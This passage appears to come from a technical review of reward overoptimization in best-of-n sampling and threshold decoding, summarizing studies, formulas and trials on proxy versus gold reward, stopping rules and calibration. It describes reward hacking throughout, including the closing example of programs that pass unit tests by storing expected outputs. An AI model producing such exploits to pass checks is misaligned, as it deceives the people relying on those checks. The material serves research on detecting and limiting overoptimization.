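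A smaller upper bound on loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller. These bounds also contain the square root of one over the probability that the base model writes a top-ranked answer. If that probability is one in a million for both the proxy and the gold reward, the bound multiplies the typical error by 2,000. Since regret can't exceed 1 on this scale, the bound is uninformative unless the typical error is below 0.0005.

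In the experiment, Aminian and colleagues used OLMo-2 1B to answer prompts from AttaQ, a dataset that tests whether models give harmful answers, and had a language model judge the results. With ArmoRM 8B, a strong reward model, normalized harmlessness scores ranged from roughly 0.50 to 0.85 across the plotted settings. With the weaker Beaver 7B, they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.52. Under best-of-n with Beaver, harmlessness fell at large n. Softening reduced this loss, but using the better reward model improved harmlessness much more than softening did.

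### Which results apply to threshold decoding

Kwa and colleagues' two theorems about high scores apply directly if the threshold is a raw score, draws are unlimited and errors are independent of quality, but they describe only what happens as the threshold rises without limit. Huang and colleagues' error inequality also applies directly and covers every threshold.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem doesn't formally cover thresholds, because it requires every answer to remain possible at every setting. However, if gold reward rises and then falls along the percentile scale, the average gold reward of passing answers still has at most one peak as the threshold rises. Once a barely passing answer is better than the average passing answer, raising the threshold further only removes better-than-average answers, so the average falls.

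The regret bounds for InferenceTimePessimism and soft best-of-n support the general idea that a selection rule should be able to use many samples without always choosing the one with the highest score. They don't show that a hard threshold is the best way to do this.

None of these papers analyses a threshold that changes while the system is drawing, but a bound covers that case. If a rule draws m answers on average and returns one of them, it can't make any answer more than m times as likely as the base model does, because the expected number of times an answer appears among the draws is m times its probability under the base model. By the inequality above, the average error is then at most √(m × ε²), however the rule adjusts its threshold. An adaptive rule that averages ten draws therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error than one that averages a hundred, but the bound for best-of-10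 is at least as small.

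## Measured curves of gold reward against selection pressure

The theorems don't determine whether gold reward keeps rising, levels off or falls as selection gets stronger. That depends on the reward model, so researchers measure it by selecting harder and harder on the proxy reward and plotting the gold reward of the selected answers. If the curve has a peak, an engineer can read off how much pressure to apply and convert it into an acceptance rate.

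### A large model in place of human judges

Each point on such a curve averages the gold rewards of many answers, far more than people could rate. In their 2022 study, Gao and colleagues therefore used their large gold model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers for training the proxies and scored the answers that best-of-n returned.

Later studies have reused the design. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) pairs a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 and 160 million. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

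A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor substitute for the measured curve. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story judges on labels from a larger gold judge, then used the trained judges to train language models. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on test pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered directly produced the language model with the higher peak gold rating. One model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and later fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. These numbers come from training, so they don't carry over to best-of-n.

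### The 2022 law

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

R = d(a − b × d)

R is the gain over the base model's average, in standard deviations of gold reward. The coefficient a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains shrink. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

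The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

| n | KL divergence | Gold reward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Going from 16 draws to 147 raises gold reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and overshooting to 1,000 lowers it by half that much. An engineer who isn't sure where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early.

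Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller b and a higher peak gold reward.

More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though a and b did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. The size of the base model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter base model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

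Gao and colleagues suspect that b mostly reflects answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, since ordinary noise in the scores wouldn't make gold reward fall.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold reward also has errors, since it was higher for the pothole answer than for the correct answer.

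Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested a similar formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. For exponential weighting at small KL divergences, they prove that the gain is approximately

A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' law, with A in place of a and B in place of −b. With gold reward measured in standard deviations, A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, so A = 1 means a correlation of about 0.71. A negative B means the gain starts to level off, but it won't necessarily fall.

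Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gains on the rest. Using both terms gave more accurate predictions than using A alone. But the tests stop at a KL divergence of 0.10, which is lower than even best-of-2's 0.19. They support the early part of the curve but don't show where human ratings would peak.

### How preference data limits useful pressure

Gao and colleagues' study had no formula for the effect of data. Four years later, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias argue that the highest achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and that the optimal KL divergence grows with log M.

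Their argument combines two limits, both for gold rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A rule with KL divergence K can raise average gold reward by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the rule can do no better than find the best of about 2pM answers. Together these give

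gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If 2pM is 100, the gain can't exceed 3.04σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 4.6 doesn't raise this limit. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about n = 270, and threshold decoding reaches it by accepting the top 1%. The bound applies to any rule that uses the comparisons to choose an answer, so it holds for every threshold.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come close to the bound, with √M in place of M inside the logarithm. Together, the two results imply that the useful number of draws grows at a rate between √M and M, so 100 times as many comparisons would justify 10 to 100 times as many draws.

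The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets, which ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, covered between two and 1,000 prompts. The researchers then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

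For the smallest proxy model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than the alternatives, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. The pattern also held, a little less tightly, with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. Exponential weighting gave nearly the same fits as best-of-n, which suggests that the data limit the peak under more than one selection rule. The experiments did not include a threshold.

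The returns to data are small: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

These fits describe the height of the peak but not what happens after it. Aouad and colleagues write that performance "can plateau or degrade". A threshold that is too strict only wastes computing if gold reward levels off, but it also returns worse answers if gold reward falls. In the theory, the curve levels off because the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A fall in practice is therefore a sign that the trained reward model overrates its top-scoring answers. The experiment also caps n at 8,192, so if gold reward was still rising at that point, its recorded peak would be there.

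### Caution about unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters answer GSM8K problems, which have known answers. A small reward model called OASST chose among up to 512 answers to each problem. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when OASST chose among 512 answers.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network on ordinary answers from the base model to predict the internal features that the reward model's layers compute for each answer. The prediction error is small for answers like those in the training set and tends to be large for unusual ones. The system scales the reward and the error to the same spread, subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward, and returns the answer with the highest result.

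The table gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, so the other two columns test it on unfamiliar problems. (BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.)

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
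| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, choosing the best n would recover nearly 8 points of accuracy without changing the reward model's scores. Adding the penalty raises the peak by another 3 points and makes the choice of n matter much less. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most typical answer, so no stopping rule can make up for the reward model's errors there.

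In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong answer first out of 1,000 answers to a word problem about laundry. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. That answer also ignored the instruction to put the final number after a special mark. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better detection of reward hacking.

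The method needed a fairly strong penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The features also mattered, since accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the second network learned to predict the output of a random network instead.

Caution changes the scores but not the selection rule, so threshold decoding could also use it. Threshold decoding could then reject an unusual answer with a very high reward.

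### From a measured peak to an acceptance rate

Suppose an engineer has measured a best-of-n curve and fitted a = 1 and b = 0.25. The curve peaks at d = 2, so the KL divergence there is 4. For best-of-n, solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147. For threshold decoding, solving log(1/w) = 4 gives w = e^−4, so the equivalent threshold accepts about the top 1.8% of answers and takes about 55 draws on average.

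This conversion assumes that both rules earn the same gold reward at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the law to best-of-n, and gold reward under a threshold may differ. In their experiments, the relationship between KL divergence and gold reward depended on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward.

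Matching the two methods on proxy reward gives a somewhat stricter threshold. Best-of-147 has a win rate of 99.3%. A threshold has the same win rate when it accepts a fraction w = 2/148, or 1.35%, of samples, which takes 74 draws on average.

The best-of-n curve is also enough to check the conversion, because the two rules differ only in how they weight the percentiles. If the law held exactly for every n, it would determine the gold reward at each percentile, and therefore that of any percentile threshold. Under that assumption, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, a threshold gives a gold reward of about 1.01 at any setting from 55 to 147 average draws, compared with 1.00 for best-of-147. The best setting is about 87 draws, or w = 1.1%. At 1,000 draws, well past the peak, the threshold gives 0.94 and best-of-1,000 gives 0.95.

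Under this law, the threshold's main benefit is reaching the peak with fewer draws. It gives almost no extra gold reward, and it does slightly worse than best-of-n if it is too strict.

The conversion is less accurate when the errors are concentrated at the top. In the earlier example, with hacks in the top 0.1% of scores, a threshold with the same KL divergence as the best n accepts the top 8.5% and gives a gold reward of 0.946, while the best threshold accepts only the top 4.5% and gives 0.955. In both examples, matching KL divergence makes the threshold too lenient, which is safer than making it too strict. Real curves are also noisy, and working back from them to individual percentiles magnifies the noise, so it is better to choose the threshold directly from the gold-scored answers if they are still available.

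### Curves for individual prompts

An acceptance rate taken from an average curve applies the same pressure to every prompt, but the right pressure can vary widely between prompts. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. With one recent 8-billion-parameter reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, but on the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy peaked at 16.2% at n = 256 and fell to 4.9% at n = 8,192.

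Yano and colleagues explain the fall by the spread of the scores. Correct answers usually score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often vary more. The higher average decides which answer wins when there are few draws, but with many draws the winner comes from the far upper tail, where answers from the group with the wider spread are more common. They found this combination in 71% of cases, although in many of them the turning point may lie beyond any practical number of draws.

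If both groups have normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose half of the answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The formula gives n of about 260. Threshold decoding also becomes less accurate when the threshold is too high. With a threshold of 3, 84% of the returned answers are correct, after an average of 11 draws. This falls to 79% after 69 draws with a threshold of 4, and to 60% after about 890 draws with a threshold of 5. Accuracy has already fallen by 69 draws, well before 260, so the formula is at best a rough guide for setting a threshold.

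Yano and colleagues also use the formula to stop best-of-n early on individual problems. After at least 32 draws, their method fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring one as representing the correct answers. If the lower-scoring curve is wider, the method stops sampling at the estimated turning point. With a budget of 8,192 draws and the same reward model, this used 28% fewer draws and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, about half the accuracy of a fixed n of 256.

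## Trials of threshold rules on language models

The curves in the last section all come from rules that return the highest-scoring answer, so they are only indirect evidence of how a threshold would perform. Since 2025, several groups have tested rules that stop once they find a good-enough answer. Most wanted to reduce computation, and only some judged the selected answers with something other than the reward model that selected them.

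### A score with a zero point

Rho and Lee begin with the data. Their annotators see a set of answers and can either pick one or reject them all. If R_i is the score of answer i, the probability that an annotator picks it is

P(pick i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j))

The sum is over the available answers, and the 1 represents rejection, which always scores zero. When only one answer is available, it has a 50% chance of being chosen over rejection if it scores 0 and a 68% chance if it scores 0.75. A positive score therefore means "acceptable", and annotators can apply a stricter standard to a factual question than to a poem.

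The zero point is correct only if the training data keep the natural share of rejections. Suppose annotators pick each of two answers 20% of the time and reject both 60% of the time. Resampling the data so that the three outcomes are equally common adds log 3, or about 1.1, to every score. An answer that annotators would reject three times out of four then scores zero and looks borderline.

Under the selection rule, the system samples answers in batches and stops after a batch if the best answer so far scores above a threshold. If no answer has passed the threshold by the end of the last batch, the system abstains or returns the best one. With one answer per batch, this is threshold decoding with a cap, and with a single batch it is best-of-n with a final check.

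Rho and Lee tested two ways of setting the level. The "inference accelerator" keeps it at zero, so it accepts a batch's best answer as soon as the reward model rates it acceptable. The "alignment guardrail" raises the level with the number of draws N, using

F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

Here F(s) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score s or less, and τ_N is the level after N draws. The left-hand side is the chance that all N answers fail to beat the new level, and the right-hand side is the chance that a single answer fails to beat zero. If 1% of answers to hard prompts score above zero, at least one of 32 draws will score above zero 28% of the time. The formula raises the level until only about one answer in 3,200 passes, so the chance that at least one of the 32 passes is again 1%.

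To find hard prompts, the researchers drew 150 answers to each of 500 prompts. They kept the prompts where the reward model passed at most one of the 150 answers, few enough to make a true pass rate of 5% implausible. The resulting levels were 0.260 for 4 draws, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

This calibration doesn't use a gold reward. If the reward model wrongly passes a tenth of the bad answers to a prompt, about 15 of the 150 will pass, and the prompt won't count as hard. The calibration set therefore leaves out the prompts where the reward model makes its worst errors.

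### Early stopping against a stricter bar

In this small trial, a language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. An answer was acceptable if its gold reward was above zero. The same classifier, with random noise added, also generated the 10,000 simulated choices used to train the reward model, much as in Gao and colleagues' design. This simulated annotator used the same standard for every prompt, so the trial didn't test whether the zero point adapts to context.

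With best-of-n, false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32. The table gives the results for a budget of 32, with both threshold rules using two batches of 16. (Rho and Lee give the number of test prompts as 1,000, but their counts for each rule add up to 2,000.)

| Rule | Answers that passed | Unacceptable answers that passed | Acceptable answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, scored above 0 | 1,749 | 210 (12.0%) | 74 |
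| Fixed level of 0 | 1,735 | 225 (13.0%) | 73 |
| Guardrail, 0.599 then 0.748 | 1,116 | 63 (5.6%) | 548 |

Stopping early at a fixed threshold of zero cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but produced 15 more false acceptances than best-of-32. On the hardest prompts, where no answer is acceptable, stopping early can't help, because both rules make a false acceptance whenever at least one of the 32 draws scores above zero. It can make a difference only when both acceptable and unacceptable answers pass the threshold, and then it helps only if the highest-scoring answer is worse than the typical passing answer.

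The guardrail's 70% reduction came from combining a stricter cutoff with abstention, but the guardrail also withheld 548 acceptable answers, about a third of those it had found. Best-of-32 could use the same cutoff and abstain when no answer scores above 0.748. With the same draws, it would abstain on every prompt the guardrail leaves unanswered, because any batch of 32 whose best score beats 0.748 also passes the guardrail's final check. The trial didn't include this version, so its results can't separate the benefit of the threshold rule from the benefit of being allowed to decline.

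Best-of-n would also return more unacceptable answers in use than the table shows. Without abstention, it returns the 177 that scored below zero as well, for a total of 387, or 19% of prompts.

Mean gold reward kept rising with n, so by the definition used so far this trial had no range of overoptimization, even though false acceptances doubled. Extra draws found better reviews on most prompts, but on hard prompts they gave bad reviews more chances to get past the scorer. At n = 32, the mean was 0.486 for best-of-n and 0.466 for the guardrail. The guardrail's mean probably includes answers it would have withheld, since 94% of the answers it passed were acceptable and their mean should have been higher.

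### Learning the level while drawing

Kalayci and colleagues apply Weitzman's rule to a prompt whose score distribution is unknown. Their benchmark κ is an estimate of the 99th percentile of the scores for that prompt. They convert each score v into a utility,

utility = min{1, 2 / (1 + e^(κ − v))}

which they interpret as the chance that a user accepts the answer. An answer one point below the benchmark has a utility of 0.54, and one 0.2 points below has a utility of 0.90. Above the benchmark the utility stays at 1, so the search gains nothing from a still higher score. Adding a constant to every score on the prompt changes nothing either.

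The algorithm repeats four steps after a minimum number of draws:

1. Fit an exponential curve to the upper half of the scores, after exponentiating them.
2. Estimate the benchmark from a cautious version of the curve, with a thinner tail.
3. Calculate the reservation value from an optimistic version, with a fatter tail.
4. Stop if the best answer so far has at least that utility, and return it.

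The two versions differ less as data accumulate. With a confidence parameter of 0.1, the optimistic tail is 73% wider than the fitted one after ten draws and 33% wider after a hundred. Uncertainty therefore makes the rule harder to satisfy at first. A simpler variant does not use a reservation value and stops when the utility reaches a target such as 0.9.

The researchers tested the adaptive rule on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They drew 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. For utility targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive rule needed 15–35% fewer draws than best-of-n to reach the same average utility, with the largest reductions at the strictest targets. When best-of-n had the same average number of draws on each prompt, the adaptive rule found the higher score more than 54% of the time at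 most cost settings, counting ties as half. A rule given the exact percentiles would win about 60% of such comparisons, so having to learn the level reduces the advantage.

The same reward model selected and judged the answers, so these results measure efficiency, not gold reward. They still bear on hacking, because the limit on harm is proportional to the average number of draws. Taking 15–35% fewer draws lowers that limit by the same percentage. The flat top of the utility curve adds only limited protection, because an overrated answer that scores far above the rest will generally clear the benchmark, even though it also raises the estimate. The system then stops and returns that answer.

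*BEACON*, the Bayesian stopping rule from the section on search theory, was evaluated with independent measures. The researchers checked answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and had answers to general instructions from AlpacaEval compared with GPT-4's. The rule assumes that scores are normally distributed and draws at least three answers and at most 32. Like Kalayci and colleagues' rule, it returns the highest-scoring answer drawn. The table compares best-of-32 with early stopping, with the average number of draws for early stopping in brackets.

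| Language model | Reward model | Maths accuracy | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nemotron 70B | 33.4% / 32.8% (15.8) | 25.0% / 23.5% (14.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork 8B | 31.0% / 32.0% (16.1) | 24.0% / 22.5% (14.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | 55.2% / 54.0% (6.5) | 36.0% / 33.5% (7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Skywork 8B | 55.0% / 54.0% (7.0) | 35.0% / 33.0% (8.0) |
| Grok-3-mini | Nemotron 70B | 95.5% / 94.8% (5.0) | 94.0% / 92.8% (4.0) |
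| Grok-3-mini | Skywork 8B | 95.0% / 94.2% (5.5) | 94.2% / 93.4% (4.3) |

Early stopping gave slightly worse answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons. If 32 draws had been enough to cause overoptimization, stopping after seven or eight should have improved the answers. With Llama and the Skywork reward model, the one exception, early stopping lowered the average reward but raised accuracy by one point. One such result in twelve could easily be chance.

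*BEACON* was more accurate than best-of-n at the same average number of draws because it takes more draws on prompts whose scores vary widely. This could backfire with an imperfect scorer, since Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers often have the wider spread. The method also replaces extremely low scores with the current mean so that they don't distort its estimates, but leaves extremely high ones unchanged. Its optimality guarantee assumes an accurate reward model, and *BEACON* suggests combining several reward models to measure how reliable each score is.

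### Thresholds on the secondary goals

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) adapts Simon's idea in a method called SITAlign, which maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires only that others, such as harmlessness, reach a set level. This resembles Selten's separate aspirations for separate goals, except that no level of the maximized reward counts as enough.

The researchers used GPT-4 to help set the harmlessness threshold. They drew 20 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and sorted them into six equal score ranges. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so they set the threshold at −12. Up to a tenth of the passing answers were therefore harmful by GPT-4's judgement, even before any selection.

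SITAlign works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. Take ten likely next tokens from the base model.
2. For each token, estimate the final score on every goal by completing the answer and scoring it.
3. Give each secondary goal a weight, which is zero if the goal is already expected to reach its level and positive otherwise.
4. Choose the next token at random, favouring tokens with a high weighted total.

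The constraint applies to the expected score, so an individual answer can still fall below the level. The weights are also approximate, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long.

SITAlign was compared mainly with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted sum of all the rewards. On a safety dataset, SITAlign improved the helpfulness "win-tie rate", the share of answers GPT-4 judged at least as good as the baseline's, by 22.3%. With humour as the secondary goal, the improvement was about 10%. Multi-objective decoding did better on the secondary goals, as expected, because it keeps trying to increase them. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold lowered helpfulness, while the win-tie rate for harmlessness rose slightly and then levelled off.

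GPT-4 is a different judge from the reward models, though the researchers had also used it to choose the threshold. The results suggest that raising a secondary score past a sufficient level lowers helpfulness and has little benefit. They don't show whether the method reduces reward hacking. SITAlign still maximizes the helpfulness score and would be as vulnerable to errors in that score as any other method that maximizes it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* concludes that the effect on reward overoptimization is an important question for future research.

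### Calibrating the level on what comes out

SITAlign's threshold is set using ordinary answers, but the answers a system returns have been selected by a search. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this difference matters in image generators, where the same problem arises. The system generates images one at a time and releases the first whose estimated risk is low enough, or abstains if none of N images passes. One vision-language model estimated the risk by checking each requirement in the prompt, such as the number of objects, and a newer model from the same family served as the independent judge.

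The researchers first chose a threshold by pooling individual images and aiming for an average loss of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that threshold fixed, the loss among released images rose from 0.234 to 0.310 as N grew from 4 to 16.

On any single prompt, raising N, the maximum number of draws, makes a release more likely but doesn't change the average quality of the released answer. It does change which prompts the released answers come from. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 50% of draws pass and 5% of those are bad. On hard prompts, 2% of draws pass and half of those are bad. With one draw per prompt, few released answers come from hard prompts, and 6.7% of all released answers are bad. More draws increase the share of released answers that come from hard prompts, so the bad fraction rises to 8.4% with up to four draws and 15% with up to 16.

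Yin and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the whole procedure. They run it on 400 separate prompts at many thresholds, have the judge score only the images the procedure releases, and add a margin for sampling error. The margin is √(log(1/δ) / 2m), where m is the number of released images and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.1 and 175 released images, the margin is 0.08. They then pick the most lenient threshold whose loss plus margin is at most 0.30.

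With N = 16, this lowered the loss from 0.310 to 0.162, while the share of prompts that received an image fell from 57% to 44%. People who checked the released images found at least one error in 28% of them, down from 38%. But much of the improvement came from no longer treating several images for one prompt as independent evidence, as pooling had done. A simpler correction, calibrating the threshold on one image per prompt, lowered the loss to 0.196 by itself.

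When the researchers replaced the requirement checks with ordinary reward models, which give a single overall score, no threshold met the target. A good average can also hide bad results on hard prompts. For prompts with nine or ten requirements, the system released an image only 5% of the time, and the average loss was still 0.398.

A threshold also has to be recalibrated when the models change. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studies agents that check and repair their own plans. It estimates how often the checker accepts a bad plan from how much its verdicts vary when it checks the same plan repeatedly. For eight configurations of Qwen models, the estimate was too low by 0.16 to 0.31. For Llama 3 8B, it was about right, but the estimated rate of wrongly rejecting good plans was too low by about 0.53. The method doesn't work for a checker that always returns the same verdict on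 a given plan, as a reward model normally does, so the engineer needs labelled examples.

### Should failures lower the bar or raise it?

Selten's decision maker lowers an aspiration that proves infeasible, and Rothschild's discouraged shopper accepts prices they would have refused earlier. Rho and Lee instead raise the aspiration level after every failed batch. Under their rule, whether an answer is accepted can depend on when it appears. If the system checked after every four draws, an answer scoring 0.6 would pass at the 12th draw, where the level is 0.517, and fail at the 20th, where it is 0.659.

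A third group, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), found in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* that the best threshold is constant. They studied models that revise their own code up to ten times and keep the best version. The score is zero if the code fails its tests and otherwise depends on how much time and memory it uses. Each revision carries the same penalty, and the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. The threshold doesn't need to change because the score can only go up, so once another revision isn't worth the penalty, no later one will be. Across three models and four settings for the value of a good score, this rule achieved a higher value after penalties than a fixed number of revisions or an adaptive method from earlier work. Hammar and colleagues treated the score as the true value of the code and had no separate gold reward.

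The constant level maximizes the score minus a penalty for searching when the searcher knows how scores are distributed. A falling level suits a searcher who has to learn the distribution and would rather accept a low score than get nothing. The rising level limits the chance of accepting a bad draw.

The table covers a prompt where every answer is unacceptable but 1% of them score above zero. The system draws up to 32 answers and abstains if none passes.

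| Level | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 for 16 draws, then low enough that 5% pass | 63% |
| 0 throughout | 28% |
| Rises by the guardrail formula, checked after every draw | 4.0% |
| Rises by the guardrail formula, checked after 16 and 32 draws | 1.5% |
| Starts high and falls, but never below the guardrail's level for 32 draws | at most 1% |

The last row combines the two approaches. The system could start with a high aspiration, lower it as draws fail, and abstain when it reaches a floor. If the floor is strict enough for the full budget, the way the aspiration is lowered can't add false acceptances on such a prompt. The combination would use more draws than the guardrail, which stops sooner on easy prompts, and none of these trials tested the combination.

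Whether to raise or lower the threshold after failed draws also depends on why they failed. Raw scores from a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so a run of failures may only mean that the model scores every answer to this prompt low. Lowering the threshold corrects for that. If the scale has a meaningful zero, this explanation is much less likely, and repeated failure suggests that the base model can't answer the prompt. Lowering the threshold then mostly lets in answers that users would reject.

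### The comparison still missing

Recent work on reward hacking at inference has mostly tested remedies other than thresholds. Yu and colleagues change the scores, and Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top few candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic predicted scores as the number of candidates grew. The researchers tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates on 60 cases, ten times each, and measured both safe task completion and safety violations. No single temperature was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and they describe the benefit as modest. Work on stopping rules, such as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), still treats the problem as a trade-off between reward and computation.

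None of these trials compares a hard threshold with best-of-n at the same average proxy reward and then checks gold reward. This experiment would take little extra compute, because Kalayci and colleagues' design already produces 960 scored answers for each of 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model. A stronger reward model could score the same answers once to provide the gold reward, and the researchers could then apply both rules to these answers at any setting without generating more.

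## Resampling until a pass/fail check succeeds

In the most common form of threshold decoding, a coding system writes a program, runs unit tests (short checks of the program's output on chosen inputs) and tries again if any test fails. The tests give only two scores, pass and fail, so any program that meets the threshold also has the highest possible score. Stopping at the threshold and maximizing the score therefore return the same answers, and this case doesn't need an experiment to compare them.

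### Why the two rules coincide

Suppose best-of-10 draws ten programs, three pass, and it picks one of the three at random. That program is a random draw from the programs that pass, and so is the first one to pass under threshold decoding. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the equivalence by giving each candidate a random arrival time, so that picking at random among the passing candidates is the same as taking the first of them to arrive.

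The rules still differ in how much of the budget they use and in what they do when no program passes. In that case, best-of-n returns a failing program, while a threshold rule can abstain. In Iyengar's simulations with programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass solved about as many problems as using the whole budget, but used 5–25% less of it.

Stopping at the first program that passes doesn't reduce the selection pressure compared with maximizing reward. If 1% of programs pass, either rule makes each passing program up to 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single sample. An engineer could lower the threshold on a graded score, but the only lower threshold on a pass/fail check accepts every program.

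### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Let p be the share of the base model's answers that are correct. The check passes a share t of the correct answers (the true positive rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). A draw is correct and passes with probability tp, and is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The acceptance rate w is the sum of the two, so

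share of accepted answers that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. With at most N draws, the probability of finding a passing answer is 1 − (1 − w)^N, and Iyengar's formula for success is this probability times the share above. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, every accepted answer is correct, however rare correct answers are.

On a hard prompt, 0.1% of draws might be honest solutions that pass, and 1% might be exploits that pass. An exploit here is a program that satisfies the tests without solving the task, for example by storing the expected outputs. Exploits would then make up 1/1.1, or about 91%, of accepted answers.

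| Maximum draws | Returns an honest solution | Returns an exploit | Nothing passes | Success if exploits never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.95% | 9.5% | 89.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 60.8% | 33.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% | under 0.1% | 63.2% |

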